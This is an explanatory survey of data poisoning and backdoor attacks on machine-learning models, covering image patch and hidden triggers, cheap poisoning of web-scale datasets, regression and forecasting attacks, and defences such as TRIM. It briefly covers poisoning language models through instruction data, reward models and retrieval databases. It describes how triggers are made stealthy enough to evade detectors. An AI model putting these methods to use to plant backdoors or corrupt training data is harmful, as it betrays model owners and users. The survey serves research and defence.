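# Data poisoning and backdoor attacks on neural networks: from image patches to text, time series and forecasting

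## How training data can be used to attack a model

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds, alters or relabels some of the training examples so that a model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. On every other input, the model works as its owner expects. Poisoning is the most common way to plant a backdoor.

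The trigger can be a patch of pixels, a phrase, a sound or a short run of values in a series of measurements. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the first backdoors of this kind in deep networks. One of their models read traffic signs normally but mistook a stop sign with a yellow sticker for a speed-limit sign. Researchers have since extended the attack to text, speech, decision-making agents and forecasts. Work on defences has grown too. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 defence papers published between 2018 and 2025.

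### Training as the minimising of a loss

A neural network is a function f with a large number of adjustable numbers, its weights, which the symbol θ stands for as a group. Given an input x, such as the pixels of an image, the network computes an output f(x; θ), such as a probability for each of ten classes. Training requires examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, each an input with its right answer, and a loss L, which measures how far an output lies from that answer. The training algorithm looks for the weights with the smallest total loss:

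θ* = the θ that minimises Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Training starts from random weights, or from those of an existing model (fine-tuning), and changes them in many small steps, each meant to lower the loss on a few examples.

The formula measures error against the answers in the dataset, whether or not they are true, and every example adds a term to the sum. Suppose a model has a single weight c, which it outputs for every input, and the loss is the squared error. With nine training examples whose answer is 10, the total loss is smallest at c = 10. If an attacker adds a tenth example with the answer 110, the training procedure still correctly minimizes the loss, but the minimum is now at the new average, (9 × 10 + 110) / 10 = 20.

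With only one weight, the model settles on a compromise value of 20, which fits none of the ten examples. A network with millions of weights can often fit both the clean and the poisoned examples if something in the input distinguishes them. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) attributes backdoors to this excess learning ability. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) cites a similar theoretical result by Manoj and Blum (2021) that linear models with surplus parameters can memorise more backdoor data and are more susceptible to attack.

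### Poisoning, backdoors and adversarial examples

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) sorts poisoning attacks by what the attacker wants to go wrong. An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the model's error on inputs in general. A targeted attack aims to cause errors on a few chosen inputs, such as photographs of one person, without altering those inputs when the model is in use. A backdoor attack can cause errors on any input that contains the trigger, including inputs the attacker has never seen.

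Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a model's accuracy, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes that monitoring the usual performance metrics will generally reveal it. But a backdoored model passes ordinary tests because the owner's test set contains no triggers.

Cinà and colleagues list several incidents as real-world poisoning. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned offensive statements from its users, and a group of extremists submitted mislabelled pictures to corrupt Google's image search. These incidents are poisoning in the broad sense, but they involved no trigger, so they are weak evidence about how often anyone plants a backdoor.

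In a dirty-label poisoning attack, the attacker alters an input and changes its label to the one they want. In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes only the inputs and leaves every label correct, which makes the poison harder to find by checking images against their labels.

Adversarial examples are a different kind of attack, although the result can look the same from outside. The attacker takes a finished model and computes a small change to an input, often too small for a person to see, that makes the model err. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) notes that this changes only the input, not the model. Finding the change usually requires optimising against the model, with many queries. A backdoor attacker can skip that search because they chose the trigger before the victim's model was ready, but they need some influence over how the model is made. Gu and colleagues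 regard adversarial examples as bugs in non-malicious models. They expect backdoors to remain possible even if those bugs are fixed, because people build networks to recognise properties of inputs and treat those inputs differently.

The same ideas apply to language models. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, describe attacks through the examples that teach a model to follow instructions and through the reward model that scores its answers during later training. They also include attacks that place a few poisoned documents in a database the model uses when answering, though these are a borderline case because the model isn't trained on the documents.

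### What the attacker can reach

A threat model describes what the attacker knows and controls. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, name three ways to insert a backdoor: poisoning the training data, manipulating the training procedure, or modifying the weights directly. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series*, divide attacks on time-series models the same way.

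The weakest attacker can only add examples to the training set. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) describes an attacker who adds a few samples but has no access to the learning system. The backdoor forms when the victim trains a model on the poisoned data. Such an attacker may not know which model the victim will train, so they usually design the poisoned examples against a surrogate model that they train themselves, and hope the examples also work on the victim's model.

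An attacker can poison training data scraped from the web by buying expired domains. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images afresh. When a domain expires, whoever buys it controls what later users download from it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that 60 US dollars would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M (40,000 images in a dataset of 400 million). For 1,000 dollars, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets they examined, depending on the dataset. The buyer of a domain controls the images but not the captions, which are stored in the published list.

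Datasets built from Wikipedia are also vulnerable because its official snapshots copy articles in a predictable order. An edit made just before an article is copied stays in the snapshot even if a moderator reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, and six of the ten datasets have since adopted the integrity checks they recommended.

These shares are far smaller than much of the research has assumed. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) compared published threat models with practitioners' replies about their own systems. It found that most poisoning papers let the attacker alter 10 to 30% of the training data, which did not match the practitioners' accounts. For a model trained on the open web, an attack that needs a tenth of the data is much less worrying than one that needs a ten-thousandth.

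Training a large network takes computing power that many users lack, so some outsource the whole training process. In the case that Gu and colleagues analyse, the user sends the network's architecture and the training data to an outside provider, which returns the trained weights. The user then accepts the model if it is accurate enough on a private validation set. A dishonest provider can add poisoned examples or change settings such as the size of the training steps, but it must keep the architecture the user specified, or the user would notice.

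Attackers can also change the training code, since much of it comes from open-source libraries. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) lists access to the model's inputs at the time of use as optional for attackers who change the code, but required for those who change the data or the model. NIST gives a stricter requirement, describing backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

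**Direct editing of weights.** An attacker who has the trained model may be able to plant a backdoor by changing its weights, without any poisoned examples. Li and colleagues cite an attack that did this to ResNet-18, a common image classifier, by flipping 84 bits out of the 88 million that stored its weights. A tampered model usually reaches its victim as a download. Anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, a public repository, and Choudhary and colleagues point out that the person who downloads it cannot see how it was made and has only the weights to judge it by.

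Checks on such downloads have been poor in the past. When Gu and colleagues looked through the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pre-trained models, they found 22 entries with no checksum (a short code for verifying that a file is the original). Another model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on it mentioned the mismatch.

Each of these powers includes the ones before it, so someone who publishes a finished model could also have poisoned its data or tampered with its training. Li and colleagues observe that the defender's position worsens as the attacker's power grows. A user can clean a suspect dataset before training on it, but may have no training data to inspect when given a suspect model.

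### The backdoor objective and its measures

Whatever the route, the attacker wants one set of weights that does two jobs. Li and colleagues express this as a sum of risks, which in practice become losses that an algorithm can minimise. Leaving out their extra term for how visible the poison is, the objective reads:

minimise over θ: [average over C of L(f(x; θ), y)] + λ · [average over P of L(f(G(x); θ), y′)]

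C is the set of clean examples and P the set of examples the attacker has chosen to poison. As before, x is an input, y its correct label, θ the weights and L the loss. G adds the trigger to an input, for instance by stamping a white square on a corner of the image, so G(x) is the triggered version of x. The target label y′ is the class the attacker wants the model to predict for triggered inputs. The first bracket is small when the model predicts the correct labels for clean examples, and the second is small when it predicts y′ for triggered ones. The number λ sets how much the second bracket counts relative to the first.

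An attacker who controls training can choose λ freely. If the attacker only supplies data, λ is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, because the victim's algorithm gives every example the same weight. With 100 poisoned examples and 9,900 clean ones, λ is about 0.01. Such a small weight can still be enough, because a large network can lower the second bracket while hardly raising the first.

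Suppose a classifier is trained on 10,000 images in ten classes, and an attacker has stamped a trigger on 100 of them and relabelled them as class 7. The poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker alters, is 100 / 10,000, or 1%. After training, the owner tests the model on 1,000 new images without the trigger. It classifies 940 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%.

The attack success rate is the share of test images that the model assigns to class 7 when they carry the trigger. It excludes images that really belong to class 7, since the model should assign those to class 7 even without the trigger. If 100 of 1,000 test images belong to class 7 and the model assigns 855 of the other 900 to class 7, the attack success rate is 855 / 900, or 95%.

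An attack's success rate and the model's clean accuracy must be judged together. A model that answers "class 7" to everything has a success rate of 100%, but its clean accuracy is 10% and no owner would deploy it. Choudhary and colleagues therefore define a backdoored classifier by two conditions. On triggered inputs, the probability of the target label must be close to 1, and on clean inputs, the error may exceed a well-trained model's error bound only by a constant small enough to go unnoticed. Whether the owner notices depends on what they can compare the model's accuracy with. Gu and colleagues suggest that the required accuracy might come from knowledge of the field, a simpler model trained in-house or a contract with the provider.

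### Windows, horizon and channels

Unlike the images in a dataset, which can be shuffled without harm, the measurements in a time series have a meaningful order. An example is the number of cars that pass a road sensor each hour. A time-series classifier assigns one label to a whole stretch of values, so the measures above apply unchanged. A forecasting model predicts later values of the series, and researchers measure attacks on it by the size of its errors.

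*BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual forecasting set-up, in which a model reads a window, a fixed number of past values, and predicts the values over a horizon, a fixed number of future steps. Many datasets are multivariate, meaning that they record several variables, called channels, side by side, such as the counts from hundreds of road sensors. Forecasting models often use the relations between channels, since a traffic jam at one sensor tends to show up at the next.

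The training examples come from sliding the window along the series one step at a time. Take ten hourly counts from one sensor: 12, 15, 14, 18, 22, 25, 24, 20, 17, 13. With a window of four and a horizon of two, they yield five examples. Now let an attacker change the sixth value from 25 to 40:

| Example | Window (input) | Horizon (right answer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 15, 14, 18 | 22, **40** |
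| 2 | 15, 14, 18, 22 | **40**, 24 |
| 3 | 14, 18, 22, **40** | 24, 20 |
| 4 | 18, 22, **40**, 24 | 20, 17 |
| 5 | 22, **40**, 24, 20 | 17, 13 |

The attacker has altered one value in ten, and all five training examples contain it, two as part of the answer and three as part of the input. In a long series, a value away from the ends appears in as many examples as there are steps in the window and horizon combined. That is six here, and 24 for a model that reads twelve values and predicts twelve. The answers are later values of the same series, so there are no separate labels to protect. Unlike the buyer of a lapsed web domain, someone who can write to the sensor's record controls both the inputs and the answers.

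The overlap also makes the attack harder. Suppose the attacker writes a two-value trigger into positions four and five, and writes the target pattern, which the model should learn to predict after the trigger, into positions six and seven. Only example 2 has the whole trigger in its window and the whole pattern in its horizon. In example 3 half of the pattern is in the window, in example 4 all of it is, and examples 1 and 5 have only half the trigger in their windows. Lin and colleagues note that this makes it hard to decide which training examples count as poisoned. They describe the extent of an attack with two figures, one for the time steps that the attacker poisons and one for the share of channels.

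## Patch triggers in image classifiers

The simplest trigger is a small pattern in a fixed place on an image. Gu and colleagues poisoned the training set by stamping such a pattern on copies of randomly chosen training images, giving the copies the label they wanted the model to predict, and adding them to the originals. Then they trained the network as usual and tested it on new images with and without the pattern.

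### Digits and street signs

Their first experiments used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. That corner is dark in every clean image, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor by accident. A network trained without poisoned images classified 99.5% of clean digits correctly.

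In one version of the attack, the attacker labelled triggered images of one digit as another, such as 1s as 5s. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of digits with the single-pixel trigger. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and each network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of triggered images. In a harder version, the network had to classify every triggered digit as the next one up, which meant recognising both the digit and the trigger. It did so for 99.4% of triggered images, and its error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained without poisoned images.

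The digit attack still worked when stamped images made up only 10% of the training set. That is a high poisoning rate, but Gu and colleagues were studying a dishonest training provider, who has little reason to use fewer stamped images. In some runs they also had to change the size of the training steps, which someone who only supplies data cannot do. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes, and found that about 75 stamped images were enough, a poisoning rate of 0.15%.

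The street-sign experiments used a detector that finds signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The triggers were pictures of a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, each scaled to about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. Gu and colleagues pasted them onto stop signs in the training images and relabelled those signs as speed limits. They give no poisoning rate for these models.

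| Model | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Average accuracy hardly changed for two of the three triggers. But all three backdoored models did worse on genuine speed-limit signs, by 12 percentage points with the bomb trigger. An owner who checked each class separately might have noticed the drop. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was a single photograph, so it shows that a physical trigger can work but not how often.

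They then tested whether the backdoor would survive if a user adapted the US model to a Swedish dataset with five classes of signs. The user kept the convolutional layers, which pick out visual features, and retrained the remaining layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. The adapted model was 74.9% accurate on clean signs but only 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. For a model without the backdoor, adapted the same way, the trigger lowered accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

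The retrained network still detected the trigger. The old output layers, which linked the trigger to the speed-limit label, had been replaced, but neurons that had fired only for triggered US signs also fired for triggered Swedish ones. When Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights of these neurons by 20 before the user's retraining, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1%. The 25% drop in their abstract comes from this strengthened version, which also lowered clean accuracy to 68.3%.

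### Why a network learns the trigger

When an attack has a single target label, every training image with the trigger carries that label. Natural features are rarely so reliable. Pointed ears suggest a cat, but some dogs have them too, and some photographs of cats don't show the ears. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a trigger as a planted spurious correlation, meaning a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but not in the world. The training algorithm uses only the data, so nothing steers it toward the features a person would use.

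The trigger is usually easier to learn as well. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the training loss on clean and poisoned images separately. The loss on poisoned images fell faster in all nine cases, and in six it was almost zero after two passes through the data. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) attributes this to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to favour the simplest predictive features over complex ones. However, *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, found cases where the backdoor worked well even though the loss fell more slowly on patch-stamped images than on clean ones.

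Turner and colleagues tested a network's reliance on the trigger by measuring its loss on its poisoned training images with and without the trigger. The loss was about as low as on clean images, and often lower, when the trigger was present, but it stayed high throughout training when the trigger was removed, so the network had not learned to recognise these images by their content. They had distorted the images to make their content hard to learn, so this is evidence about cases where the natural features are weak.

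The ordinary rule survives beside the trigger because the network has capacity to spare. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, describe the result as "learning two classifiers in one" and show how it can happen in a linear model. Such a model computes a score w·x, a weighted sum of the input's values, and chooses the class by the sign of the score. Suppose the clean inputs vary only in some directions and are always zero in the others. The weights for the unused directions then have no effect on clean inputs, and the attacker can put the trigger there. If η is the trigger, the score of a triggered input is

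w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

If the clean scores lie between −3 and 3, training can set the unused weights so that w·η = 5. Every triggered input then scores at least 2 and falls in the positive class, while the clean scores stay the same. The dark corner of the MNIST images is an example of an unused direction.

Manoj and Blum call the room for such extra rules "memorization capacity" and show that it determines how vulnerable a learning problem is. In the linear case, the number of poisoned examples the attack needs does not depend on the number of clean ones, so the poisoning rate can be tiny if the dataset is large. They also found a setting that resists the attack, in which the trigger is smaller than the margin between the classes and the learner limits the size of its weights. No permitted classifier can then fit a sufficiently poisoned training set, so the learner would see the training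 loss stay above zero.

Real data usually vary at least a little in every direction, so the trigger has to stand out from natural variation. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated how strong it must be when each class is a set of points scattered randomly around a centre. Let p be the share of one class that the attacker shifts and relabels, and s the strength of the trigger. Training tilts the weights of a linear model towards the trigger by an amount proportional to p·s. Adding the trigger to an input moves it a distance s in that direction, so the total effect is proportional to p·s². An attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong for the same effect.

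Neural networks are easier to attack because they can also learn new features. Seddik and Seddik added one trainable feature, the square of a weighted sum of the inputs, and training on poisoned data turned it into a trigger detector. The attack's effect became proportional to p·s⁴, where p is the fraction of examples poisoned and s is the trigger's strength, so poisoning a hundredth as many examples takes a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong for the same effect. In both models the loss of clean accuracy shrinks with p², so a small attack barely lowers accuracy on ordinary tests. The theory covers a single artificial neuron, but their experiments with full networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and clothing images agreed with it. At every poisoning rate, networks that could learn features needed a weaker trigger than networks with frozen features.

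The internal activity of the first backdoored networks fits this account. In the digit models, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that appeared to recognise only the trigger. The street-sign models had no such filters, perhaps because the stickers appeared at many sizes and angles. However, three groups of neurons in their last convolutional layer fired only when a sticker was present.

### From visible patches to hidden triggers

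Anyone who looks at the training images can spot a white square in the corner. Chen, Liu and colleagues made the trigger harder to see in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* by blending a whole pattern into the image:

triggered image = α·k + (1 − α)·x

Here x is the original image, k is a pattern of the same size, and α is the blend ratio. At α = 0.2, each pixel is one-fifth pattern and four-fifths original image. The attacker can use a low ratio in the training data, which someone might inspect, and a higher one to trigger the backdoor.

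They tested this on a face-recognition model trained on about 600,000 photographs of 1,283 people. With 115 poisoned images containing faint random noise at α = 0.2, the attack success rate was 54% when the test images had noise at the same α and 97% when they raised α in the test images to 0.5. The poisoned model's accuracy on clean images was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% for a model trained without the poisoned images.

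An attacker standing in front of a camera cannot blend noise into the picture, so Chen, Liu and colleagues also used glasses as a trigger. With purple sunglasses that were faint in 57 training images and fully visible in the test images, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. With large black-framed glasses and the same number of images, it succeeded only 7% of the time, perhaps because these glasses cover less of the face. Results were mixed when five volunteers wore real glasses, and the attack then required real photographs among the poisoned images. With sunglasses, 40 poisoned images were enough for complete success on two volunteers, but 200 were not enough for the other three.

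Blending hides the trigger pattern but leaves the false label, which can expose the attack. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to look for suspicious examples in a training set of 50,000 images, of which 100 were poisoned. Among the roughly 300 images that fitted their labels worst, about 20 were poisoned, and a person could see that these were mislabeled.

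Stamping only images that already belong to the target class works poorly, because the network can classify them by their content without relying on the trigger. Even when Turner and colleagues stamped a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. They therefore made the content harder to learn before adding the trigger. One method used an image generator to move each picture slightly towards another class. The other, which worked better, used a technique from adversarial examples to add a small distortion that raised the loss of a separate, already trained classifier. All the distorted images they inspected still matched their labels. With 75 of them, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes, and clean accuracy did not noticeably change.

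Later clean-label attacks target other stages of data preparation. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes an attack on training sets that mix original and generated images. The attack inserts the trigger into the internal representation of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

**A different trigger for each image.** A trigger shared by all poisoned images gives defenders something to search for. Neural Cleanse, for example, looks for one small change that sends every image to the same class. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, avoided this with a second network, g, that produces a separate trigger for each image. They trained it together with the classifier. In a tenth of cases, on average, the classifier received an image with its own trigger and the target label. In another tenth, it received an image with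 some other image's trigger and the correct label, which taught it to ignore mismatched triggers. The rest were clean. They also added a diversity loss for pairs of images x and x′:

‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

Nguyen and Tran trained a generator to make a different trigger for each image. Its loss included a term that is large when two different images have similar triggers. Without this term, the generator produced the same trigger for every image. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. When Nguyen and Tran swapped triggers between images, the classifier still gave the correct label in 88% to 97% of cases, depending on the dataset.

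Their attacker needs full control of training, but the attacker in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) only needs to poison data. An encoder network hides a short string in an image as faint noise that differs from image to image. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time on 200 classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and poisoning 2% was enough for a success rate above 95%. The backdoor also survived fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, much better than patch and blended triggers did.

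How specific these triggers are depends on the data. When images carried a trigger made for another image, the attack's success rate fell to 23.3% on ImageNet but was still 98.1% on a set of celebrity faces. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that a trigger made for one face works on others because faces are so alike. The triggers are "invisible" in the sense that the images looked natural to the eye. On a standard measure of pixel change, the images scored much closer to patched images than to blended ones.

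**Triggers in the frequency spectrum.** A triggered image can look normal and still have an unusual frequency spectrum. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies for gradual changes in brightness and high frequencies for abrupt ones. Natural photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, and the sharp edges of a patch add high ones. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, found strong high-frequency traces in every type of trigger they examined, including blended and invisible ones. They trained a detector on clean images and images with random blocks, noise, shadows and blends, but none of the real triggers. It detected 98.5% of triggered images on average. For the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, it detected 90.5%, compared with 1.4% for a detector that used the pixels.

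Zeng and colleagues then designed smooth triggers without these traces. They had to optimise new triggers because filtering the high frequencies out of an existing one made the attack too weak. Other attackers placed the trigger in the spectrum itself. *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (2021) converts an image's colour channels, to which human vision is less sensitive, into frequencies, sets a chosen band to a fixed strength and converts the result back. *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023) points out that this trigger still shows up in the spectrum. A detector like that of Zeng and colleagues might therefore catch it, even though a person looking at the picture would not.

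Hammoud and Ghanem (2021), in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, chose frequencies by testing a clean network. They disturbed one frequency at a time and replaced those that caused the most errors with fixed values. Replacing a component changes each image by a different amount, so the pixel pattern varies between images. The changes were tiny, but the attack needed more poisoned images than a patch does. On CIFAR-10 its success rate was 1.5% with 50 poisoned images, 72% with 100 and 99% with 500. This fits the trade-off between trigger strength and poisoning rate that Seddik and Seddik derived.

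### What the patch attack takes for granted

All of these triggers depend on every image having the same grid of pixels, which lets the attacker know where the trigger will be. Even small shifts in its position can matter. When Turner and colleagues trained with random flips and crops of two pixels, a trigger in one corner became almost useless, and they had to repeat it in all four corners. Sentences and recordings vary in length and have no equivalent fixed position.

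The attacks also depend on discrete labels. The attacker changes a label from one class to another or, in a clean-label attack, picks the class to poison. The backdoor works if the target class scores higher than the others by any margin. A time-series classifier works the same way, so a fixed run of values can replace the patch. But to attack a forecasting model, the attacker has to specify every number in the target pattern and decide how closely the forecast must match it.

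Finally, the trigger fits inside one training example. Stamping an image changes only that image, and the whole trigger always appears with that image's label. This does not hold for a time series split into overlapping windows, because one trigger can appear in several windows and some may contain only part of it.

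## Poisoning without a trigger, from regression to forecasting

Indiscriminate and targeted poisoning use no trigger, so the attacker needs access only to the training data, not to the inputs the model later receives. Cinà and colleagues note that some targeted attackers must know the target inputs when preparing the poison, and that such an attack is unlikely to work on other inputs, even of the same class.

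### Choosing the most harmful training point

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, studied a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. They looked for the one extra training point, with a fixed false label, that would do the most damage. The damage depends on the model that the victim trains afterwards, so the attacker faces one optimisation problem with another inside it:

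choose P to maximise L(V; θ_P), where θ_P = the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P; θ)

D is the clean training data, P is the poison, and L is the total loss over a set of examples. The inner problem is the victim's ordinary training on D and P, which produces the weights θ_P. The attacker measures the damage on V, a separate set of clean examples. In a targeted attack, V contains only the chosen inputs, paired with the answers the attacker wants. The attacker minimises the outer loss in this case, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) calls this a min-min problem.

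Trying every possible image and retraining each time would take far too long, so Biggio and colleagues started with a copy of a real image, gave it the false label and changed it in small steps. The best boundary for a support vector machine must satisfy a known set of equations. They used these equations to calculate how the boundary would shift if the image changed slightly, and so which change would raise the loss on V fastest. After each step they updated the classifier and repeated the calculation.

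Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of MNIST digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images per classifier. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than a random image with a flipped label did. The poisoned image also came to resemble the digit it was falsely labelled as. For example, the foot of a 7 labelled as a 1 became straighter. But one image is about 1% of such a small training set, and results varied widely between runs. The attacker also knew all the training data, an assumption they describe as generally unrealistic but useful for a worst-case analysis.

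Early attacks of this kind worked only where the attacker could solve the inner problem exactly, according to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020). Attackers cannot do this for neural networks, so they approximate the solution. One method follows a few training steps and calculates how changing the poison would have altered their result.

Another method compares gradients, the directions in which training moves the weights. To make the network classify one photograph of a dog as a cat, the attacker adjusts the poisoned images until a training step on them moves the weights in nearly the same direction as a step on that photograph labeled "cat". Ordinary training on the poisoned images then teaches the network the wrong label for the dog, although the photograph is not in the training set. This method needs much less computing, and it made possible the first targeted attack on networks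 trained from scratch on ImageNet.

### Regression and trimmed loss

A regression model predicts a number, which gives the attacker more freedom. Earlier attacks on classifiers fixed the label of each poisoned example and adjusted only the input. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) adjusted both the input and the answer. They attacked linear regression, which predicts a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, on data scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The attack copies random training points and moves their answers to the opposite end of the range. It then moves each copied point in the direction that most increases the model's error. In effect, this pushes the point further from the line that fits the clean data and pulls the fitted line toward it.

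The experiments used 1,400 records from each of three datasets: doses of warfarin (a drug that prevents blood clots), interest rates on loans, and house prices. Poisoning rates ranged from 4% to 20%. In the worst case, the mean squared error was 155.7 times that of the unpoisoned model.

At a poisoning rate of 20%, the warfarin dose predicted by one common type of linear model changed by at least 93% for three-quarters of patients, and by at least 359% for a tenth of them. At a rate of 8%, the predicted dose still changed by at least 75% for half of the patients. The paper's introduction describes the 93% figure as an average, but the results table lists it as a quantile.

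An attacker can do much of this damage without knowing the training data. Jagielski and colleagues computed poison on substitute data and used it against the real model. In ten of twelve comparisons, the resulting error was 0.89 to 1.30 times the error caused by poison computed on the real data. They also designed a faster attack that needs only the mean and covariance of the data and the ability to query the model. It draws random points from a distribution with that mean and covariance, moves their inputs to the ends of the range and sets each target value to whichever extreme raises the loss most. On the house prices, this attack took about a tenth of a second, compared with more than five minutes for the optimised attack, and was usually only slightly less harmful.

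**Trimmed loss.** Their defence, TRIM, fits the model only to the points that agree with it best. Suppose the training set has n clean points and p poisoned ones, and the defender knows p but not which points are poisoned. TRIM works as follows:

1. Fit the model to n points chosen at random.
2. Measure the error of this model on all n + p points.
3. Keep the n points with the smallest errors and fit the model again.
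4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

The one-weight model from earlier had nine answers of 10 and a poisoned answer of 110. If TRIM's first random choice includes the poisoned point, the model is fitted to eight 10s and one 110, and its output is their average, about 21. The poisoned answer is then about 89 away from the output, while the clean ones are about 11 away. TRIM drops the poisoned answer, and the next fit gives 10.

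In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, TRIM kept the error within 1% of the unpoisoned model's in all cases. Older methods that remove outliers did much worse, because the poisoned points resembled ordinary data. One of them, Huber regression, made the error on house prices 3.28 times higher than with no defence.

TRIM also has a limited mathematical guarantee. Let α be the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. For ordinary least squares, the best possible trimmed fit has an error at most 1/(1 − α) times that of the unpoisoned model, measured on some subset containing a share 1 − α of the clean points. With α = 0.2, the error is at most 1.25 times as high on a subset containing 80% of the clean points. TRIM always stops, but it may not find that best fit.

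Later work has tested defences more widely and against harder attacks. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, tested a new defence on 26 datasets and found it effective against earlier attacks and one of their own. However, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, got past TRIM and other leading defences with an attack that also aims to make the poison hard to detect. Their attacker knows the data and the model but not the defence. In some cases, the defended model did worse than an undefended one.

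Stealth makes each poisoned point less harmful, so the attacker needs more of them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider poisoning many points realistic for sensor data, since many devices come from the same few suppliers and share weaknesses. They also criticise TRIM and most other defences for relying on the defender to know how much of the data is poisoned. A wrong estimate can harm the model even when there is no attack. Their defence, BayesClean, needs no such estimate. It fits a model that gives an uncertainty range with each prediction, and rejects training points according to where they fall in that range. It outperformed earlier defences when the poison was stealthy and made up a significant share of the data.

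### Altering the history or the latest values

An autoregressive model predicts the next value of a series as a weighted sum of recent values. Fitting one is a regression on overlapping windows. The simplest version, x_t = a·x_(t−1), multiplies the last value by a single number a. Least squares gives

a = Σ x_(t−1)·x_t / Σ x_(t−1)²

The series 1, 2, 4 gives a = (1·2 + 2·4) / (1² + 2²) = 10/5 = 2, so the next forecast is 2 × 4 = 8. If an attacker changes the last value to 3, a becomes (1·2 + 2·3) / 5 = 1.6 and the forecast drops to 1.6 × 3 = 4.8.

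The change lowers the forecast in two ways: it gives a smaller a, and it gives a smaller value to multiply by a. An attacker may be able to do only one of these:

| Where the attacker changes 4 to 3 | Fitted a | Last value used | Next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Only in the input to the fitted model | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Only in the training data | 1.6 | 4 | 6.4 |
| In both | 1.6 | 3 | 4.8 |

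*Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) describes an attacker who knows the fitted model and changes only the recent values it uses to forecast. Despite the paper's title, this is closer to an adversarial example than to data poisoning. It is also an easier problem, because the attacker doesn't have to work out how the changes would affect training. With a linear model and a simple limit on the changes, standard methods find the best attack directly.

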